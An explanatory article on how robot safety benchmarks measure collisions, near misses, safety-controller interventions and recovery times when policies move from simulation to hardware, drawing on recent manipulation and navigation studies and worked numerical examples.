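# Safety Benchmarks for Robots Transferred from Simulation: Collisions, Near Misses, Safety-Controller Interventions and Recovery Times

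## From simulator to physical robot: what a safety benchmark records

A robot safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests that records what a robot does to its surroundings while it carries out an ordinary task. These tests often measure how often the robot collides with something, how close it comes to objects it does not hit, how frequently a separate safety program overrides it, and how long it takes to return to normal after a disturbance. Engineers can measure all four in a simulator and again, usually on a much smaller scale, on the physical machine.

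The robots covered here are wheeled machines such as delivery and cleaning robots, arms and hands that grasp things, and machines that walk on two or four legs. The harm is accidental, as when a robot following a normal instruction, with no attacker involved, knocks over a glass or clips a doorframe. Whether a robot would refuse a dangerous instruction is a separate research question with its own benchmarks. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, similarly separated physical safety from cybersecurity, standards and ethics, and found that most of the work concerned physical safety.

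### Training in a simulator, then moving to hardware

The program under test is the policy, usually a trained neural network that turns a robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, laser distances) into actions (wheel speeds, joint movements). Some policies do one thing, such as walking. A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam, 2026) explains that developers build a VLA by adapting a model already trained on images and text from the web, so that its knowledge carries over to physical control. The survey also reviews evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

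A simulator computes, in small time steps, how a modelled robot and its surroundings move and what the robot's sensors would register. Walking policies mostly learn in simulation by reinforcement learning. The policy, a neural network, tries actions, a scoring rule rewards some outcomes and penalises others, and the training program adjusts the network to favour actions that scored well. An episode is one attempt, from a set start to success, failure or time-out. A single graphics card can run thousands of simulated robots side by side. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports training a humanoid's walking policy in 15 minutes on one card, with rough ground and random shoves included.

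Sim-to-real transfer means running a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) did this with a four-legged Unitree Go1, without further training. Their policy followed speed commands about as well as the robot's built-in controller and recovered better from large disturbances.

Transfer does not always go so smoothly and often takes more than one round. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives six steps: building a simulation that contains every variable that matters for the job, reducing its differences from the real world as far as possible, choosing training methods that tolerate the remaining differences, training the policy, testing it on the real robot, and using the real results to correct the simulator and retrain. The policy first runs on the physical robot in the fifth step, and any dangerous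 behavior is best caught before then.

It makes sense to test safety in simulation first because a simulated collision breaks nothing and takes little computing time, and the tester can replay the same episode with one thing changed. In *MANIGUARD*, a benchmark for robot arms, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that dangerous situations are too varied, and real damage too hard to undo, for robots to learn safe handling mainly from physical failures. They ran more than 23,000 simulated episodes. Physical tests are much smaller. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) ran 66 trials of an object-search method on a real four-legged robot, compared with 2,000 episodes in the method's simulated benchmark.

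### The reality gap

The reality gap is any difference between the simulator and the physical world that changes what the robot senses or what its actions do. Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue many of these differences. Five matter most for safety figures.

- Contact physics: real materials deform and real friction varies with speed, while simulators typically use simplified point contacts, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip on the robot.
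- Motors and delays: most simulated motors deliver the commanded force at once, whereas real ones lag, and a sagging battery weakens them further.
- Sensing: simulated depth cameras return clean distances, while real ones produce noise and missing patches that depend on the surface in view.
- Surroundings: simulated rooms are tidier and geometrically simpler than real ones.
- People: simulated humans follow preset movements with a few basic reactions, and real humans do not.

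Aljalbout and colleagues point out that laboratories commonly add protections such as virtual walls to the physical robot but leave them out of the simulator. On hardware, these protections interfere with the policy's commands in ways that never occurred in training.

The same survey separates the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in the two settings:

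$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $J$ its average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. One gap can be large while the other is small. A robust policy can perform equally well in a crude simulator and in the world, and a policy that has learned to exploit a simulator's errors can score very well in simulation and fail on the robot. A collision rate could replace $J$, but the absolute value would then hide whether the simulator overstates collisions, which wastes engineering time, or understates them, which leads to physical damage.

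In trials by Chua and colleagues, a Boston Dynamics Spot searched a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a backpack. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (0.455), compared with a rate of 0.539 in simulation. The operator hit the emergency stop twice because the robot was about to walk into a glass wall, and in five other trials the robot entered an off-limits area. Its depth camera was usable to 3 metres, compared with 5 metres in simulation. The physical test also used eleven kinds of target, some of them small, instead of six, so the drop in success combines the effects of the reality gap and a harder task. The two glass-wall incidents, surely the most important events for safety, count in the success rate only as two of the 36 failures.

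### Distribution shift, and randomising the simulator

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations, observations or dynamics in a policy's training and those in its use. The reality gap causes a shift when a policy moves from simulator to hardware, but shifts also occur without a simulator, as when a policy trained in one kitchen is used in another. Determining which shifts raise which safety figures is harder than defining the term.

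The usual defence is to randomise the simulator during training, a technique called domain randomisation. The training program repeatedly draws new values for properties such as friction, the robot's mass, lighting, sensor noise and the delay between command and movement. A policy that works across the whole range has a fair chance of working with the real values, if they fall inside it. In one variant, the program widens the range as the policy succeeds. But randomisation can only vary what the simulator models. Few simulators model the battery, for example, so most can't vary its voltage.

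### One incident, four measurements

A hypothetical delivery robot is moving along an office corridor at 0.8 metres per second when a trolley knocks it, turning it to face a cardboard box 80 centimetres away. The policy keeps commanding full speed.

The robot also has a safety controller, a separate program that checks the policy's commands and changes or stops any that break its safety rules. This controller's only rule is to brake when anything is within 40 centimetres ahead. The designers require 20 centimetres of clearance around obstacles, so the robot's safety margin is its distance to the box minus 20 centimetres. The margin is positive while the robot is safe and zero when it is exactly 20 centimetres from the box.

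In the simulator, the motors respond to the brake command after 0.1 seconds, during which the robot covers 8 centimetres and comes within 32 centimetres of the box. It then slows at 1.6 metres per second squared on the simulated floor. Stopping distance is $v^2/2a$ for speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, which gives 20 centimetres, so the robot stops 12 centimetres short of the box. On the physical robot, the motors take 0.2 seconds to respond, and dust on the floor cuts the deceleration to 1.0 metres per second squared. The robot has 24 centimetres left when braking begins but needs 32 to stop, so it hits the box at 0.4 metres per second.

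| Time after the bump | In the simulator | On the physical robot | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Robot swings towards the box, 80 cm away | The same | Start of the recovery time |
| 0.5 s | Box 40 cm away; the controller replaces "drive on" with "stop" | The same | One intervention |
| 1.1 s | Robot halts 12 cm from the box | Robot touches the box at 0.4 m/s | A near miss in the simulator, a collision on hardware |
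| 5.5 s | Robot is back within 10 cm of its route, and stays there | Robot is still backing away | Recovery time of 5.5 s in the simulator |
| 9 s | Robot continues its delivery | Robot is back within 10 cm of its route, and stays there | Recovery time of 9 s on hardware |

The intervention count is the same in both columns, so a tester who compared only the count would conclude that the simulator had predicted the incident perfectly.

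Each entry also depends on a definition that someone has to choose. The simulated run contains a near miss only because the designers asked for 20 centimetres; had they asked for 10, it would contain no event. Recovery time similarly depends on when the clock starts. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts it when the system enters an unsafe or degraded state, not at the disturbance. In the simulated run, the margin reaches zero about 0.8 seconds after the bump, so by that definition the same recovery takes 4.7 seconds.

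Safety data are easy to record in a simulator. The test data for *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) include a log with the positions of robot and human at every step and a flag for every collision, from which distances and near-miss periods can be calculated. A physical robot produces no such log. Testers have to detect contact using a bumper, a jump in motor current or their own observation, and they often measure distance with the same imperfect sensors that steer the robot. The hardware that detects obstacles may also lack a safety rating. The tests in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) included a Pepper robot intended for a public library. Its camera spotted most objects but was not safety-rated, so the bumper was a critical protection.

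### Exposure

A collision count means little unless it is divided by exposure, the amount of activity that produced the collisions. Wang and colleagues list several possible measures of exposure, including episodes, distance, operating hours and opportunities for contact.

Suppose the delivery robot touches something ten times in 200 deliveries, which take 40 hours and include 50 encounters in which it comes close to an obstacle. That is one contact per 20 deliveries, one per four hours, or one per five encounters. A rival robot also makes ten contacts in 200 deliveries, but it is faster and works in busier corridors, so it finishes in 20 hours and has 500 encounters. The rival has the same contact rate per delivery, twice the rate per hour, and a tenth of the rate per encounter. A building manager might reasonably care about the hourly rate, while an engineer deciding which policy handles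 obstacles better would want the rate per encounter.

The choice of denominator matters just as much with real data. Peng and colleagues tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, before and after extra training on safe demonstrations. Before the training, it engaged with the objects in only 41% of episodes and broke a safety rule in 54% of those. Afterwards, it engaged in 84% of episodes and broke a rule in 21% of those. The violation rate therefore fell by more than half among episodes with engagement, but only from about 22% to about 18% across all episodes.

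*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of violations by the number of "triggered events", occasions when a particular safety rule applies, such as the start of a grasp or the release of an object. In its simulated kitchen tasks, bad contacts were the most frequent violation by raw count, but per triggered event they were about as likely as unstable releases, which occurred far less often.

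### Task success is a separate measurement

None of the four measurements depends on whether the robot finishes its task. An episode can succeed safely, succeed unsafely, fail safely or fail unsafely, and a plain success rate merges these four outcomes into two. Safe success means completing the task without breaking any safety rule, so how demanding it is depends on the rules. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) counts only collisions as violations, while ManiGuard's rules for robot arms also cover spills, tipping and steps done in the wrong order.

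Agents often complete a task unsafely. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six navigation agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Depending on the agent, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included contact with an obstacle, which was recorded when the simulator cut a forward movement short. For robot arms, Peng and colleagues found violations in 6–21% of successful episodes, and two policies with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in violation rate.

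More successful policies are not reliably safer. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, Huang and colleagues found that more successful policies broke fewer rules per triggered event, with a correlation of −0.99. On the more complex kitchen tasks the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that more successful policies broke more rules, but this result rests on five policies and is not statistically significant. It is enough to rule out using success as a stand-in for safety, but not to conclude that more capable policies are less safe.

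A policy can also look safe by doing nothing. The arm policies that Peng and colleagues tested without extra training appeared safe in 78–83% of episodes, yet broke a rule in 30–54% of the episodes in which they engaged with the task. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids rewarding inaction by using the share of successful tasks that were free of collisions as its main task-level safety measure, but this ignores every collision in a failed episode. That is a large omission if the results for robot arms carry over to navigation, since Huang and colleagues found that the risk per triggered event was 1.7 to 7 times higher in failed episodes than in successful ones.

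## Collision rates: what counts as a contact, and divided by what

A benchmark's designers choose both the numerator and the denominator of its collision rate. In the corridor example the robot clearly hit the box, but many cases are less clear. A gripper might brush a glass without moving it, or push a plate that then pushes the glass. Benchmarks differ on whether each of these counts as a collision. Designers rely on different kinds of evidence: the simulator's record of contacts, how far an object moved, how much force it took, an estimate of the damage, or an observer's judgment. Switching from one kind to another can halve a robot's collision rate, and can also change how much a safety measure seems to help.

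### Did the object move?

SafeLIBERO is a simulated benchmark for robot arms working at a tabletop. Each scene has a task and a hazard, which here means an object that the robot has no reason to disturb. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* uses the benchmark's published rule. An episode counts as a collision if, at any control step,

$$|\Delta x| + |\Delta y| + |\Delta z| > 1\ \text{mm}$$

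where the three terms are the distances the hazard has moved along each axis from its starting position. (If the hazard moves by script, the starting position gives way to wherever the script last put it.)

Because the threshold applies to the sum of the hazard's movements along the three axes, the distance needed to reach it depends on direction. A hazard that slides along one axis has to move 1 mm, while one that moves equally along all three has to move only 0.58 mm in a straight line. Only the hazard's position matters, so spinning on the spot doesn't count, and neither does anything that happens to the other objects on the table. An episode can count as a collision even if the robot never touches the hazard, for example if it shoves a bowl and the bowl nudges the hazard.

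By this rule, π0.5 with no safety controller collided in 83% of 1,600 episodes with a stationary hazard. It finished the task in 60% of the 1,600 episodes, but finished it safely in only 15%.

For this policy, most collisions counted at a 1 mm threshold were more than harmless nudges. In the paper's replay of the recorded actions, the hazard moved a median of 148 mm, and it moved more than 10 mm in over nine in ten collisions. A 10 mm threshold would therefore still give a collision rate of at least 75%.

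The threshold matters more once the robot has some protection. The paper compared two versions of a safety controller, one that guarded only the gripper end of the arm and one that also guarded the wrist and forearm. The fuller version's collision rate was lower by 6.12 percentage points at a 1 mm threshold and by 5.12 at 10 mm, so about a sixth of its advantage at 1 mm came from preventing pushes of less than 10 mm. The collisions that remained under the fuller version were also milder, with a median displacement of 32.5 mm.

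### Did the robot touch it?

The same paper also recorded whether the robot itself touched the hazard, in separate tests covering six patterns of hazard motion. The last column here is the difference between the first two.

| | Hazard moved by more than 1 mm | Moved, and the robot touched it | Moved without a touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 66% | 54% | 12% |
| π0.5 with the safety controller | 27% | 13% | 14% |

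The controller cut collisions by 58% when measured by movement and by 76% when measured by touch. The improvement came entirely from fewer episodes in which the arm touched the hazard. Disturbances without a touch became slightly more common.

Objects in the gripper are one likely reason. A carried box can knock over a glass without the robot touching the glass, and this controller protects the arm but not the object it holds. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested a different controller on SafeLIBERO with and without protection for the held object. Adding that protection reduced collisions from 23% of episodes to 9%. A benchmark that counted only contacts between the robot's body and the hazard would miss much of that difference.

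Another problem with counting touches is that simulators report some contacts between objects that are visibly apart. A simulator usually stores a detailed surface for each object, which the simulated cameras show, and a simpler shape, which makes contacts faster to compute. In MuJoCo, the physics engine behind SafeLIBERO, the simpler shape can stick out beyond the visible surface.

Wilkinson and colleagues recounted their collisions to remove this artefact. They kept a collision only if the visible surfaces overlapped or if the hazard moved although the engine had recorded no contact. Fewer than one in ten of the collisions were of the second kind. After the recount, 89% of the collisions remained for π0.5 alone, but only 41% remained with their safety controller running.

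The artefact therefore inflates the careful robot's count far more than the careless one's. A robot that runs into objects overlaps with both shapes, while one that steers closely around the visible surface often clips only the invisible rim. After the recount, π0.5 collided in 77% of episodes without the controller and 9% with it. If the survival shares apply to episodes, the uncorrected figures would have been about 86% and 21%, and the controller would have seemed to cut collisions by a factor of four instead of nearly nine.

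Phantom contacts can also cause real ones, because the engine responds to any contact with a force. That force pushes the arm off its commanded speed, and the arm may then hit an object it would otherwise have missed. Wilkinson and colleagues list this as one reason their controller didn't reach zero collisions.

The choice of rule seems to affect the ranking of methods less than their collision rates. When Wilkinson and colleagues went back to the 1 mm rule, they found the same statistically clear differences between methods, although the leader changed in two close comparisons. Collision rates are hard to compare between papers, even when the benchmark and policy are the same. π0.5 alone collided in 83% of episodes in the first paper and 77% in the second, and finished its task in 60% and 49%, respectively. The second paper used a different collision count, a faster control loop and slightly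 different success criteria, and the published figures don't separate the effects of these changes.

### How hard was the contact?

Definitions of contact based on touch or displacement leave out force. Industrial safety standards limit it for contact with people. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. The limits come largely from research on when pressure starts to hurt. If the robot presses or traps somebody, the force limit is 140 newtons for the chest and 65 newtons for the face. For a brief knock, the specification allows twice as much on most of the body, but not on the head. ISO added this material to ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in the 2025 revision.

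The pressure limit is separate because the same force does more harm through a sharp edge than through a padded surface. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so a simulator that treats contact as a few points cannot calculate it realistically. On hardware, testers can measure both force and pressure by driving the robot into an instrument that imitates the stiffness of the relevant body part.

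These limits are useful for judging a robot that might bump into a person, but they don't cover objects. A force that a person would barely feel on the chest may break a wine glass. Household benchmarks need limits for objects too, but there is no standard table of them.

### How much damage would it have done?

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on for two existing simulators that gives the robot and every object a health score. The score starts at 100 and falls as damage accumulates.

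For mechanical damage, the program looks at each part of an object at each simulation step and splits every contact force in two. One component lies along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and its sum over all contacts, $F_\parallel$, mostly reflects knocks and drops. The remainder, $F_\perp$, mostly reflects squeezing and steady pushing. The damage in that step is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - \mathcal{E},\ 0)$$

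where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the part is to knocks and to squeezing, $\mathcal{E}$ is the load it can take without harm, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond that. The program subtracts $d$ from the part's health, and an object is only as healthy as its worst part. One of the two simulators also models temperature and liquids, so there the add-on can subtract health for a scorched toy or a wet laptop.

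Suppose a wine glass has $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a threshold of 10 newtons and a $\Lambda$ of 0.5 points per newton. It loses no points from an 8-newton tap and 10 points from a 30-newton knock that lasts one step. It loses 20 points if a gripper squeezes it with 14 newtons for ten steps, although the force is less than half as great. The formula has no term for the length of a step, so if the steps were half as long, the glass would lose 40 points from the same squeeze unless somebody also halved $\Lambda$.

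Balaji and colleagues used the scores to test GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, without extra training. Safe completion here means finishing the task with no damage, and health is the average for the whole scene.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
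| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

Scenes with the scrubber lost 15 health points on average and scenes with the microwave door lost 66, but a yes-or-no flag would make the two look about equally dangerous, since GR00T completed both safely less than a tenth of the time. This seems to me the best argument for grading severity, because a strict rule can flag nearly every episode and then no longer distinguish minor damage from serious damage.

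The last row shows a different problem, which is that a tester who looked only at successes would miss nearly all the harm. Every successful transfer to the microwave was free of damage, but if a fifth of the episodes kept a health of 100, the failed attempts must have averaged about 12 to bring the overall figure down to 29.

The scores depend on thresholds and rates that someone has to choose by hand for each object, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas approximate the real physics of breakage. A health of 34 is better read as "much worse than 85" than as a forecast of what would happen to a real microwave. The cut-off for safety also varies within the paper. The GR00T tests allowed no damage, while the tests of policies trained on human demonstrations allowed each object to lose up to 5 points. A policy for wiping a countertop completed the task in every episode, and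 35% of those episodes were safe under the 5-point limit.

### What did the person watching think?

Balaji and colleagues judged safety by eye on hardware, because physical objects have no health score. They trained two policies in simulation and ran them on a Franka arm, a common research robot. One learned from demonstrations by people who had no information about damage. The other learned from a larger set, after the researchers removed every episode in which any object's health had dropped below 95. Each policy tried ten times to put a cereal box on a shelf and ten times to pour water into a cup. Toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop counted as unsafe.

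The first policy behaved unsafely in 15 of its 20 trials (75%) and the second in 3 of 20 (15%). They completed the task nearly equally often, in 14 and 15 trials, but only one of the first policy's successes was safe, compared with 13 of the second's.

Twenty trials is a small number, but the gap is wide enough that a few doubtful judgements wouldn't close it. The bigger limitation is that an observer will notice a fallen bottle or a puddle on a keyboard but miss a hairline crack or a strained joint inside the robot. The project's simulator would count both of those as lost health, so "safe" rules out more kinds of damage in the simulated results than in the physical ones.

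This switch from instruments to human observers is common. The multi-link filtering paper used the 1 mm rule in simulation, but for a physical arm, an observer noted whether it touched the hazard. The physical counts in that paper should be compared with its simulated touch rates, which are much lower than the movement-based rates it reports first. Peng and colleagues had an operator score their physical trials of ManiGuard because the program that scores the simulated trials needs every object's exact position.

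### Rules about a whole episode

The criteria so far each apply to a single moment, such as a contact, a shift in position or a force. Some behaviour is unsafe only because of the order of events. A robot can safely carry a jar or open one, but carrying an open jar risks a spill. ManiGuard's rules can express this kind of sequence. The benchmark has 200 base tasks in six families, each with its own safety rule.

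| Family | The robot's task | The safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Fetch an object from among crowded tableware | Nothing falls or tips over; in some tasks, no liquid spills |
| Cabinet | Put an object into a drawer | Neither it nor the obstacle falls or tips over |
| Stack | Take an object out of a stack | Nothing falls or tips over |
| Lid | Put a lid on a container, then move it | The container stays on the table until the lid is on, and never falls |
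| Jar | Close a jar, then carry it | The jar stays on the table until closed, and never falls or tips over |
| Dusty | Clean a container, then pour food into it | The robot never touches or drops the food |

Each term in these rules has a physical definition. An object has tipped over if it leans by more than 45 degrees in the Clutter and Cabinet families, 30 degrees in Stack and Jar, and 15 degrees if it holds liquid. Liquid has spilled if more than 15% of its simulated particles have left the container.

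To check a rule, the program turns it into an automaton, a machine that has a fixed set of states and moves between them in response to events. The first half of the Jar rule needs only three states. The automaton starts in "waiting". If the jar closes while it is on the table, the automaton moves permanently to "satisfied". If the jar leaves the table while still open, the automaton moves permanently to "violated". At every simulation step, the program reads the positions of the objects, works out which statements are true ("the jar is on the table", "the jar is closed") and updates the automaton. The result is a verdict on each rule and the exact step of any violation.

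Three details affect the rates. The program only monitors the robot, so a robot that breaks a rule can still complete the task. The program doesn't count violations that occur before the robot has touched something relevant to the task, on the grounds that the robot didn't cause them. And a robot that never closes the jar doesn't break the rule, as long as it doesn't move the jar. Peng and colleagues chose this because a rule that required the jar to be closed eventually would have mixed up safety with task success.

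ManiGuard is much more tolerant of contact than SafeLIBERO. If a robot shoves a cup 10 centimetres across the table, the cup has moved a hundred times SafeLIBERO's threshold. In ManiGuard's Clutter family, the same shove is a violation only if the cup falls or leans past 45 degrees. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on whether the cup was next to something like a laptop. But the rules are so different that a "violation rate" from one benchmark can't be meaningfully compared with a "collision rate" from the other.

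### Policies that look safe because they do nothing

Of the four combinations of success and safety, safe failure is the hardest to interpret because it includes both a robot that tried carefully and ran out of time and one that only moved its arm through empty space.

Peng and colleagues separate these two by asking whether the robot engaged, meaning that some part of the arm touched an object relevant to the task. Since the program only charges the robot with violations after that point, the overall violation rate splits exactly into two factors:

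$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

ManiGuard tested three VLAs: π0 and π0.5, both from Physical Intelligence, and SmolVLA, a smaller model. It tested each as released and again after fine-tuning (extra training) on demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks. A motion-planning program generated the demonstrations, and the automata that score the benchmark filtered out any that broke a rule.

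| Policy, before → after fine-tuning | Engaged | Broke a rule, if engaged | Broke a rule, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 54% → 21% | 22% → 18% |
| π0 | 56% → 96% | 30% → 25% | 17% → 24% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 17% → 37% |

Before fine-tuning, SmolVLA got through 83% of episodes without a violation, but in four-fifths of those it touched nothing relevant, and it never completed a task. π0 also touched nothing relevant in about half of its violation-free episodes. A benchmark that ranked policies by overall violation rate would place both above the fine-tuned π0.5, which completed about a third of its tasks and was the least likely of all the policies to break a rule once it touched something relevant.

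Fine-tuning made π0 and SmolVLA less likely to break a rule once engaged (second-to-last column), but each engaged so much more often that violations rose overall (last column). The rate given engagement is the better measure of whether training taught the robot to handle objects more safely. Somebody deciding whether to use the robot in their kitchen also needs the overall rate, because the fine-tuned SmolVLA will break more rules per attempt than the original, which mostly sat still.

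Dividing by engaged episodes still distorts the rate, because not all engagement is equally risky. No policy broke a rule in the Clutter family. Under ordinary conditions, seven policies ran 1,155 Clutter episodes, and the robot engaged in 816 of them. Those 816 episodes add to the denominator but add nothing to the numerator. Crowded tableware may be easy to handle safely, but a lean limit of 45 degrees probably also helps explain the lack of violations.

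Fine-tuning raised the number of Clutter episodes in which SmolVLA engaged from 33 to 144. With Clutter excluded, SmolVLA's violation rate once engaged fell only from 61% to 58%, compared with the published fall from 51% to 42%. π0.5 improved whether or not Clutter is counted, and its rate outside Clutter fell from 61% to 29%.

### Successes that break a rule

Clutter has an even larger effect on the finding that 6–21% of the fine-tuned policies' successes broke a rule. Most of the successes came from Clutter, where breaking a rule seems to have been nearly impossible. Peng and colleagues publish outcome counts for each family, so the Clutter successes can be excluded.

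| Fine-tuned policy | Successes that broke a rule, all families | The same, without Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 191 (6%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| π0 | 30 of 192 (16%) | 30 of 58 (52%) |
| GR00T | 25 of 118 (21%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| SmolVLA | 12 of 57 (21%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

In the other five families, nearly half of all successes (79 of 163) were unsafe. Some of these groups are small, and SmolVLA's 92% is based on 13 episodes. Still, the published range understates how often successes are unsafe on any task that can be completed unsafely. In the Lid family, for example, GR00T completed the task eight times and broke the rule every time.

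Peng and colleagues tested whether the policies could learn the rules from more demonstrations or from being told them directly. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task. In Clutter, more demonstrations mainly raised the completion rate. In Cabinet, safe success stayed near zero throughout. They suggest that flawless demonstrations leave out the moments that matter most, such as a near-failure and how to back out of it. A policy trained only on flawless demonstrations has no example to follow when an object starts to tip.

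They also added the safety rule to the written instruction, in plain English, and fine-tuned three of the policies on such instructions. In the Jar family, the share of engaged episodes without a violation rose from 61% to 74% for π0.5, from 51% to 64% for GR00T and from 30% to 42% for SmolVLA. In the Stack family, it fell by 7 or 8 points for π0.5 and GR00T and rose by 2 points for SmolVLA, so stating the rule isn't always enough to reduce violations. The experiment doesn't show why the instruction worked in one family and not the other, because the two differ in several ways, including length.

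### Dividing by time

Engagement is recorded only as yes or no, so an episode in which the robot touches one cup for a second counts the same as one in which it handles five objects for a minute. This puts capable policies at a disadvantage. Peng and colleagues recorded when each robot first broke a rule, as a share of the time left after it first touched something. For the untrained policies and the fine-tuned SmolVLA, the typical figure was between 0 and 5% in every family where violations occurred, so they broke a rule almost as soon as they touched something. In the Stack family, the fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 typically got a quarter of the way through before their first violation. A rate per episode does not account for the considerable amount of risky handling they had done by then without a violation.

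Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 for reinforcement learning research, is an early example of dividing by time. As Balaji and colleagues describe it, Safety Gym assigns a cost to events such as colliding with an obstacle or coming too close to one. Its cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of simulation steps. Because this includes the start of training, two policies that end up equally safe can have very different cost rates if one crashed more while learning. For a robot that learns in a simulator and then moves to hardware, those early crashes do no physical damage, so the rate that matters is the one after training.

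Counting by the step also gives longer collisions more weight. If every step in contact counts as 1, a robot that leans gently against a wall for 500 steps scores the same as one that hits 500 things for a step each. Testers can avoid this by counting a contact once, when it begins, and not again until the robot has moved clear. They then have to decide how far the robot must move to be clear, or one that rattles against a table leg will register dozens of collisions in a second.

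## Near misses: measuring how close the robot came

A delivery robot that stops a few centimetres from a person's shins has the same collision rate as one that stops two metres away, but near-miss measures distinguish the two. They also tend to give results sooner, because robots usually come close to things more often than they hit them. But counting near misses requires deciding what to measure, where to set the threshold, and when one close approach ends and the next begins.

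### Distance, time and rules

Minimum clearance is the smallest distance between the robot and a person or obstacle during an episode, ideally measured between their surfaces. TouchSafeBench, the benchmark in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead uses the distance along the floor between the recorded positions of robot and person. Its robot, a Spot, is about a metre long. If the recorded position marks the robot's centre, a distance of 1.5 metres leaves only about a metre in front of the robot.

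Time to collision (TTC) takes speed into account. It is the time left before contact if both parties keep their current speed and direction:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A 1.2-metre gap between a robot and an obstacle closes in 0.8 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, but takes 4 seconds to close at 0.3 metres per second.

Time to collision (TTC) is simple to calculate only when the robot and pedestrian are heading directly at each other. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, used a "projected" TTC, which divides the distance between the two by the rate at which it is shrinking, whether or not they would actually touch. A stricter version moves both outlines forward in time and finds when they first overlap, so it has no value if the two would miss each other. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through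 Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), which tested a vehicle and pedestrians on a track, could not calculate a TTC for encounters without a collision course.

If a robot and a person approach each other along parallel lines a metre apart, at a combined 1.5 metres per second, the projected time to collision (TTC) falls to 1.33 seconds and then rises as they draw level. The stricter version gives no value because they were never on course to collide. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, only the projected version records a near miss. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) suggests reporting the lowest TTC in each episode, calculated as if everyone moves in a straight line. Testers who follow this advice still need to state which version they used.

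Some benchmarks report how long the robot's clearance is below a set margin. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) gives the percentage of time the robot spends in a pedestrian's personal space and in the smaller intimate space inside it. These zones come from the anthropologist Edward Hall's studies of people socialising. Jafari and colleagues object that fixed distances may suit people who all walk at similar speeds, but not robots, whose speeds vary much more.

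The safety margin in the corridor example covered a single clearance rule, but testers can also calculate a signed margin for more complicated formal rules. An episode's margin is the lowest value reached, and a negative value shows by how much the robot broke the rule. If a rule joins two conditions with "and", the smaller margin counts, while "or" uses the larger one. Under the rule "stay 0.5 metres away or move slower than 0.3 metres per second", a robot that comes within 0.4 metres while moving at 0.1 metres per second has a distance margin of −0.1 metres and a speed margin of +0.2 metres per second, so it passes with +0.2. Because the two margins are in different units, the designers also have to decide how much speed is equivalent to a metre of distance.

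### How a braking delay hides near misses

A robot is moving at 1.0 metres per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 0.5. The gap is 1.2 metres when the robot receives the command to stop. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared, after a delay of 0.1 seconds in the simulator and 0.3 seconds on hardware. The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped.

On hardware, the robot covers 0.3 metres during the delay and another 0.25 metres while braking. This takes 0.8 seconds in total, during which the person covers 0.4 metres, so the final gap is 0.25 metres. In the simulator, the same calculation gives a final gap of 0.55 metres.

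| Measure, up to the moment the robot stops | Simulator, 0.1 s delay | Hardware, 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum clearance | 0.55 m | 0.25 m |
| Lowest time to collision | 0.70 s | 0.43 s |
| Time spent within 0.5 m | 0 s | 0.31 s |
| Margin of the rule "always at least 0.5 m" | +0.05 m | −0.25 m |

Neither run contains a collision, so their collision rates are the same. Each extra 0.1 seconds of delay reduces the clearance by 15 centimetres. In this encounter, the robot breaks the 0.5-metre rule once the delay exceeds 0.13 seconds, but touches the person only when it exceeds 0.47 seconds. A simulator that understates delay can therefore fail to predict near misses even when it correctly predicts that there will be no collisions.

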